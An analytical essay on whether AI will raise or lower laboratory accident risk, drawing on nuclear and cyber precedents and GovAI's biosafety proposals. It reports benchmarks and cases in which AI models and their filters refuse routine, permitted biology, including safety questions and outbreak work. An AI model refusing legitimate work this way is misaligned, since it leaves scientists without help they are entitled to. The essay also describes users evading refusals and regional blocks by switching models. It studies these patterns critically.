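King expects AI to make science more reproducible, but warns that it could also "automate error". A technician's bad habit affects one laboratory, while a fault in a widely used model could affect all of its users at once. Suppose 1,000 laboratories each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident in a year, so that they average one accident a year between them. If all the risk instead came from a single shared fault with a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing each year, the average would be the same, but the accidents would come 1,000 at a time. Nuclear engineers worry about the same problem,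 which they call common-cause failure. However, once somebody reports a shared fault, the developer can correct it for everyone.

### From an accident to an outbreak

Even if AI increased the number of accidents, it could reduce the harm by making escapes rarer or smaller. The risk of an escape depends heavily on what people do in the first hours after an exposure. Ritterson and Casagrande point out that a worker who reports an exposure immediately and follows the isolation rules is much less likely to infect anyone else. An AI assistant could tell a student whom to call about an exposure at night, though a poster with a telephone number might work nearly as well.

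GovAI proposes that self-driving laboratories have standards for physical containment and for stop conditions, such as an unexpected rise in a microbe's growth rate, that would require the laboratory to halt an experiment until someone has reviewed it. Such a rule could keep a microbe from escaping after an accident, but only if the sensors can detect the problem and the software cannot override the stop.

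The average harm from an escape is very hard to estimate because a few cases dominate it. Most of the 16 escapes in the 2023 review caused few or no known infections, but the one in Lanzhou infected more than 10,000 people with brucellosis, which rarely spreads from person to person. A pathogen that spread easily could have done far more damage, and 16 escapes are too few to estimate how likely that is.

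The Lanzhou accident also shows why counting experiments isn't enough to estimate harm. The factory was making vaccine in bulk, so one mistake exposed many people to airborne bacteria. If AI leads laboratories to work with larger quantities or more transmissible pathogens, the expected harm could rise even if the number of accidents falls.

### Measuring what is missing

There is some evidence for two terms in the model. Tests such as LabSafety Bench indirectly indicate how AI might affect the accident rate, and past escapes give a rough idea of the harm. There appear to be no usable data on how many experiments with hazardous agents take place, how much AI is increasing that number, how often accidents happen when people use AI, or whether AI changes the share of accidents that become escapes. Confident claims that AI will make laboratories safer or more dangerous therefore rest mostly on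 guesses.

Researchers could measure some of this fairly cheaply. Ritterson and Casagrande proposed spending $5 million a year on biosafety research and tracking, about 0.1% of the budget of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases at the time. Laboratories that adopt AI could also count spills and near misses per 1,000 experiments before and after adopting it.

A trial like the one with 153 novices could test, under controlled conditions, whether AI changes how often beginners make minor safety errors. Participants in that trial attended about 5,700 sessions. If beginners made a minor error in one session in 100, the group without AI would make about 28. If AI halved the rate, the other group would make about 14, and a trial of that size would have slightly more than an even chance of detecting the difference. Infections are much too rare for such a trial to measure,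 so researchers would have to assume that fewer minor errors also mean fewer serious ones. That assumption is reasonable for spills but weaker for unfamiliar accidents, such as those caused by a fault in a model that many laboratories share.

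## What the two precedents imply about neglecting accidents

Nobody yet knows whether AI will cause more laboratory accidents or fewer, and AI developers have mostly left the question to others. Nuclear power and computing show what can happen when a field concentrates on one kind of harm. Governments built up nuclear safety first and turned to security late, while American cyber policy put attackers first and left many outages not caused by attacks to sector regulators or to nobody. Together, these histories suggest that neglecting either accidents or attacks is harmful, though they don't show that accidents deserve priority. In AI biosecurity, accidents get less attention than attacks.

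If AI biosecurity policy neglects accidents, useful general protections may not get built, accident rates may stay unknown, safeguards against attackers may themselves cause harm, and investigators may look only for culprits.

### Protections that work whatever the cause

American nuclear plants acquired portable pumps to prepare for an attack, and similar pumps might have limited the accident at Fukushima. People who plan only for attacks or only for accidents can easily undervalue a measure that helps with both.

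Suppose an outbreak detection system costs $10 million a year and would prevent $6 million of expected harm from attacks and $5 million from laboratory accidents. An office responsible only for attacks would reject it, and so would an office responsible only for accidents, even though its combined benefit exceeds its cost. The system would also detect natural outbreaks, which makes the case for it much stronger.

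But people who worry mainly about weapons already ask for such systems. In August 2026 the research organisation RAND published nine measures against AI-assisted bioweapons. It treated public-health preparedness as a form of deterrence, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), presumably because an attacker gains less from releasing a pathogen that health services can quickly contain. In a report on AI and biological weapons, Harvard's Belfer Center calls American outbreak detection too reactive.

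So neglecting accidents seems to do little harm to public-health measures, but it probably does more harm to safety inside laboratories. A weapons specialist worried about a stranger misusing a chatbot has little reason to ask for better safety cabinets at a university, or for a model that reminds users to check the date on the disinfectant.

### Accident rates that stay unknown

The proposed American register of cyber incidents will contain few accidents, so it will not show how common they are. The accident rate in biology is already unknown, because nobody counts how many experiments laboratories do with hazardous agents. If accident reports do not record whether the scientist was following an AI model's advice, nobody will be able to tell whether AI is making accidents more common.

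Biologists were failing to measure accident rates long before chatbots existed, so AI biosecurity's focus on misuse did not cause the gap. Laboratories and their regulators are also better placed to count accidents. But AI developers can see the questions scientists ask chatbots and the answers they get, which no regulator can. Developers already search biology conversations for signs of weapons work. They could also check a sample for dangerous advice on handling, and publish the rate without identifying anyone.

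Small laboratory accidents, such as needle pricks and spills, are the only ones common enough to study. Their rate has little direct importance if a rare pandemic accounts for most of the expected harm. But biologists could study them as nuclear regulators study near misses, by asking how close each one came to infecting someone outside the laboratory.

### Safeguards that do harm

At the Surry nuclear plant, security doors trapped an operator after a pipe burst, and CrowdStrike's security software crashed millions of computers. The equivalent in AI would be a model that refuses to give a legitimate biologist safety advice. Several teams have measured how often models refuse legitimate biology requests, but not how often those refusals put somebody in danger.

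*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of an AI model and the software that runs it as an agent. The tests used 61 routine tasks from published research and 46 invented tasks that concealed a hazard, such as a request to produce a protein that turns out to be a toxin. The systems refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly all of them refused a larger share of the routine tasks than of the hazardous ones.

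Most of the refusals came from filters that block a request before the model processes it. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself declined only 4%. These filters seem to react more to words such as "pathogen" than to the biology, so they can block someone designing an antivenom but miss a toxin in an attached file.

Laboratories use four biosafety levels, with stricter containment for more dangerous microbes. The gap between refusals of routine work and refusals of hidden hazards widened as the level rose from 1 to 3. This is worrying because a mistake at level 3 can be much more serious than one at level 1.

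Some routine tasks could also help an attacker, so Wintermute and colleagues do not claim that a good model would accept them all. Their study comes from two biotechnology companies, which probably benefit from more permissive models.

Developers disagree widely about what to refuse. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, gave 19 models the same 141 prompts about protein design, and the refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Each task came in three versions, involving a harmless human protein, a protein from a more dangerous microbe, and a toxin or a protein from an organism under the strictest controls. A score called Youden's J shows how well a model tells the harmless version from the dangerous one. In its usual form it is

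$$J = P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{dangerous}) - P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{harmless})$$

A model that refuses everything or nothing scores zero. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, but ranked only seventh by refusal rate. A high refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. Even J rests on the assumption that refusing the dangerous version is right, though one of those prompts asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which could be a step towards an antidote.

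In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), scientists Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick describe asking AI models how a soap-like compound breaks open human cells in a patient's sample, which makes microbial DNA easier to find. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused. Four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, answered with high factual accuracy for less than a dollar each. This was a single question, and the refusal affected them very little because they had other models ready.

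In a more serious case, Claude's restrictions interfered with US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention researchers' work on a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak, according to Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The article does not say that anyone was harmed.

Anthropic applies strict thresholds to dangerous biology requests even if they block some legitimate questions, according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, reports that Anthropic's newest models entirely reject biology questions with both good and harmful uses.

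The company may well be right that a strict filter does more good than harm. Suppose a filter wrongly refuses a million legitimate questions a year, 1% of them are about handling a dangerous sample safely, and one in 1,000 of those refusals leads to an infection. The filter would then cause 10 infections a year. About one in 40 of the laboratory infections in the 2023 review by Blacksell and colleagues was fatal, and at that rate the refusals would cause about one death every four years. If the filter also cuts the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people by 1 in 100,000, it saves 10 lives a year on average.

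With these invented numbers, the filter is clearly worth having. An exemption for safety questions is also worth having if it weakens the filter by less than about 2.6%. That seems plausible for questions about gloves and disinfectant, which are of little use to someone trying to make a weapon, but less plausible for a detailed question about why a virus survived a treatment.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to draw such lines. It contains 542 prompts in three tiers: 249 on topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, 149 on riskier research that verified scientists may need, and 144 on ordinary biology that a model should always answer. Advice on cleaning a bench would presumably belong in the lowest tier, even if the microbe on it is dangerous.

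A model can also answer part of a question. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training a model to give as much help as it safely can. On 620 biology prompts, this model was as safe as one trained to refuse, and scored about half a point higher for helpfulness. Such a model could explain to a laboratory scientist how to contain a virus spill without explaining how to grow more of the virus. The answer should also make clear that it is incomplete, since a scientist who mistakes a partial protocol for a complete one could get hurt.

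### Investigators who look only for culprits

The Cyber Safety Review Board examined attackers and the flaws they might use, but it never examined the CrowdStrike outage. AI developers' investigations have a similar focus. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026).

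Anthropic did not know what the scientists intended. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that it withheld their names partly for this reason. One scientist wanted help with a grant application for experiments on the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus. Anthropic said the scientists had got round its regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their work, and it banned the accounts.

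A biosafety investigator would have asked other questions, such as whether the laboratory could contain the virus, whether the staff had the right training and who had approved the experiment. The answers matter whether the scientist was planning a weapon or a vaccine, because the virus could escape during either project. Banning the account does not answer these questions, and the scientist may carry on with another model.

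Anthropic has no power to inspect laboratories, and it has good reason to suspect people who hide what they are doing. It would be unfair to expect its security team to do a biosafety regulator's job. But when developers refer a case to the authorities, they could include what they know about the laboratory's safety, and the authorities could pass that information to biosafety specialists.

A search for culprits may also discourage honest people from asking for help. A scientist who has just spilled a dangerous sample might hesitate to ask a chatbot for advice if she thought the question could get her account banned. Developers could reduce this risk by stating publicly that they do not ban people for reporting an exposure.

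### What an analogy can show

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI governance. They cover four areas: the early years of a transformative technology, international security strategy, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Much of this literature is about weapons, treaties and great-power rivalry. Work on domestic regulation, which includes lessons from nuclear power plants, is relatively new.

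Critics say AI is too different from nuclear technology for the comparison to help, because chips are harder to detect than uranium, private companies lead AI development, and AI changes quickly. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that an analogy can be useful without a close match. It can supply concepts, show what can fail, and make ambitious policies easier to discuss. People can also learn from working out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

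This defence is reasonable, but it makes analogies hard to fault, since they appear to help whether two fields are alike or different. A stricter test is whether the mechanism behind the earlier failure also exists in the new field. In the Fukushima example, officials classified a general protection as a measure against a single cause, which can happen in any government. In the CrowdStrike outage, one supplier changed millions of machines at once. That mechanism also applies to a widely used AI model, but not to a freezer of samples.

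Hatz also notes that historians have only one nuclear age to study and cannot rerun it with different policies. The cyber record adds a second case, which helps a little. Both records probably make neglect look more harmful than it is, because people study Fukushima and CrowdStrike for what went wrong. A regulator that ignored one kind of risk for decades without consequence would not become a famous case.

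### Where the comparison breaks down

CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, but nobody can withdraw a virus once it is spreading. If each infected person infects two others, one case leads to more than 1,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection. Repairing damage is therefore much less useful in biology than in computing, and preventing accidents is more valuable. Methods such as staged releases still apply to the AI model itself. If a new version gives dangerous advice, its developer can restore the old one for everybody, though this does not help a scientist who has already followed the advice.

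Laboratories are also much harder to oversee than reactors. Inspectors can visit all of the world's few hundred power reactors, but laboratories are far more numerous, and many are in hospitals and small companies. The World Health Organization's biosafety manual favours a flexible, risk-based approach because uniform rules are neither feasible nor effective in such different places, according to *Knowledge and self-reported practice of laboratory biosafety among medical laboratory professionals*, a study of hospital staff in Somalia.

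Regular peer reviews like those in the nuclear industry might suit the few laboratories with the most dangerous pathogens. For the rest, cybersecurity is the closer precedent, since it also has a huge number of users who depend on a few suppliers. An improvement to a popular AI model could reach more laboratories than inspectors could visit.

A third difference, which weakens the charge of neglect, is that laboratories already have biosafety rules, committees and officers. If an AI developer says nothing about accidents, society has not necessarily ignored them. Chan and colleagues divide responsibility among developers, cloud companies, DNA suppliers, equipment makers, laboratories, funders, regulators and public-health agencies. Scientists are also writing their own guidance. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* (Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev, 2026) explains how life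 scientists can write prompts that reduce errors and match their checks to the risk.

This division of labour makes sense for most hazards, but it works less well for the model's own mistakes. A university committee approves an experiment as the scientist describes it, and may never see a change that a chatbot suggests the following week. Each laboratory could check its model's advice, but it would take much less work for the developer to test the model once for all of them.

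The strongest reason for putting misuse first is still the severity of a deliberate release, but the historical record gives this argument limited support. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, whereas the accidental leak in Lanzhou infected more than 10,000. The influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977 was almost identical to one from about 1950, and many scientists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. But past attackers had little technical help, so the record may be a poor guide to what attackers could do with AI.

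Even if misuse is much the larger risk and deserves most of the effort, the next million dollars may be better spent on preventing accidents. Suppose misuse causes $950 million of expected harm a year and accidents cause $50 million. If the field has already spent heavily on misuse, another $1 million might reduce that harm by only 0.1%, or $950,000. If the same money would pay for the first serious work on accidents and reduce the harm from them by 5%, it would prevent $2.5 million of harm.

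### GovAI's case for biosafety

GovAI takes a similar view in its biosafety agenda, calling for more attention to biosafety for three reasons. First, laboratory accidents are a persistent and well-documented source of harm, in weapons programmes as well as legitimate research. Second, AI enables more people to attempt advanced biology, which may raise the total risk. Third, AI may enlarge a "grey zone" of hobbyists, poorly funded laboratories and other newcomers who work at the edge of the usual rules or outside them, with harmless or unclear aims.

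The record of infections and escapes supports the first observation well. The second is uncertain, because AI could also make each experiment safer, and GovAI says only that the total risk "may" rise. The third is plausible, but nobody seems to have counted grey-zone laboratories or how many of them use AI.

GovAI wants work on misuse to continue. It calls biosafety the foundation of a layered defence and says the most catastrophic risks still need their own biosecurity measures. Biosafety and biosecurity overlap in many places. Tracking dangerous samples makes theft harder and keeps untrained people away from them. Safety training and near-miss reports can expose work that breaks the rules, whatever the reason.

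Calling biosafety the "foundation" of security may be too strong. A state weapons programme with excellent containment would pass a biosafety inspection, and good biosafety might even help the programme by protecting its staff. Biosafety helps security most when careless work and suspicious work can look alike.

GovAI also expects better biosafety to help biology grow, which could offset some of the benefit. Hatz describes a model of technology races in which investing in safety increases the total risk, because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. Researchers who feel safer may similarly take on more hazardous experiments.

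GovAI prioritizes four measures. The table pairs each with a counterpart from nuclear power and suggests who would bear the cost and who could avoid it.

| GovAI's measure | Nuclear counterpart | Who would probably pay | Who could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosafety assurances for access to high-risk AI models | The IAEA's safety standards, which states must apply to projects it helps with | Laboratories, and developers that check them | Users of open-weight or more permissive models |
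| A registry of incidents and near misses | The system through which countries share reports of nuclear events | Governments, plus staff time in laboratories | Anyone who does not report |
| Safety checks by insurers, funders and investors | Plant ratings that affect insurance premiums | Laboratories, through premiums and paperwork | Hobbyists and others who pay for their own work |
| Containment standards for self-driving laboratories | Containment buildings and automatic shutdown | Laboratory operators and their customers | Owners of private equipment |

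#### Assurances before access

GovAI would require a biosafety certificate or similar assurance before anyone could use an AI model with high-risk biological abilities. This would fill a gap in developers' current checks, which focus on whether a user is trustworthy. The cost could be modest if a university's existing biosafety committee vouched for its laboratories, but a small company without a committee might have to pay for an inspection.

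A certificate shows that a laboratory is careful, but someone who works there may still intend harm. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an American army laboratory had sent the 2001 anthrax letters. Developers would therefore still need to check individual users and watch for signs of misuse.

The main weakness is that a laboratory that fails the check can evade it by using an open-weight model, as Constantinides and Quick did after being refused, or another company's model. *When AI safety blocks vaccine research* describes a researcher who could not get help with vaccine design from one model but got it from another. Marshall and colleagues call this "safeguard arbitrage" and want developers to adopt a common minimum standard.

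The measure could also push away those who most need it. Grey-zone laboratories are the least likely to have a certificate, so they would be the first to turn to models with no conditions on access. Developers could reduce this effect by accepting a cheap online course for moderately risky work and requiring inspections only for the most dangerous work.

#### A registry of incidents and near misses

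The proposed registry would build on existing systems such as the Federal Select Agent Program, but would include more participants and cover work that uses AI. GovAI also wants a common taxonomy so that laboratories describe the same event in the same way. According to Hatz, one study of nuclear and aviation reporting recommends that AI developers decide in advance which events count.

The cyber record suggests that the entry rule should be based on what happened and whether AI was involved, without first requiring anyone to establish intent. Participants should also report to the registry how many experiments they did.

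Governments would probably have to pay for incident reporting, because a laboratory's reports mostly benefit others. The easiest way for a laboratory to evade the measure is not to report. Confidentiality and lenient treatment, like American pilots get, would help with honest mistakes but do little about a laboratory that wants to stay hidden. King adds that incident reporting needs international coordination, because models, laboratories and research teams operate across borders.

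#### Insurers and funders

GovAI wants insurers, grant-makers and investors to take biosafety standards into account. Funders may have more influence than insurers over universities, which depend on grants. GovAI hopes that its measures will encourage laboratories to compete on safety instead of skipping precautions.

Insurance works poorly for very large harms. Suppose a laboratory has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of starting an outbreak that costs $1 trillion. The expected cost to society is $10 million a year, but if the laboratory could pay at most $100 million before going bankrupt, its expected liability is only $1,000 a year. An insurer would therefore have little reason to demand expensive precautions. Nuclear liability law deals with a similar problem by making operators responsible, limiting what they owe and requiring insurance or a government guarantee. Hatz cites work that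 considers the same approach for AI.

Insurers also need data to tell safe laboratories from dangerous ones, so this measure depends partly on the registry. The measure would not reach hobbyists or others who need neither insurance nor grants. In many countries that includes government laboratories, although a government can impose safety rules on its own laboratories.

#### Containment for self-driving laboratories

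A nuclear reactor shuts down automatically when certain readings go out of range, and its containment limits what escapes if the shutdown fails. GovAI's containment standards and stop conditions would give self-driving laboratories similar protection. Participants at a workshop described in RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* strongly supported a similar idea, in which a measurable trigger leads to a response agreed in advance.

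According to *Safe-SDL* (2026), the containment might include filters to clean the air, ultraviolet light to sterilise surfaces, and differences in air pressure to keep air flowing from clean areas towards contaminated ones. The system would also enforce decontamination steps, and robots would clean themselves between tasks. Most of these barriers would work whether a mistaken instruction came from the AI, a customer or an intruder.

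Stop conditions are harder to get right. If a laboratory runs 1,000 experiments a month and 1% trigger a false stop, staff must review 120 false alarms a year to catch perhaps one real problem. Reviewers may start approving everything, much as the guards at the Y-12 weapons plant grew used to false alarms. King suggests increasing a system's autonomy only after it has proved reliable with less, which would also give operators time to adjust the triggers.

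Operators would pass the cost of the equipment on to customers, so a laboratory that ignored the standards could charge less. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) describes a proposal for cloud laboratories to screen their remote customers and form a security consortium like the one among gene-synthesis companies. Such a consortium could also set containment standards, though membership would presumably be voluntary. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that securing cloud laboratories may not be enough if customers can send their requests to unregulated, decentralised equipment. A person with a second-hand robot in a garage would be outside the consortium and probably uninsured, and could run an open-weight model that requires no certificate.
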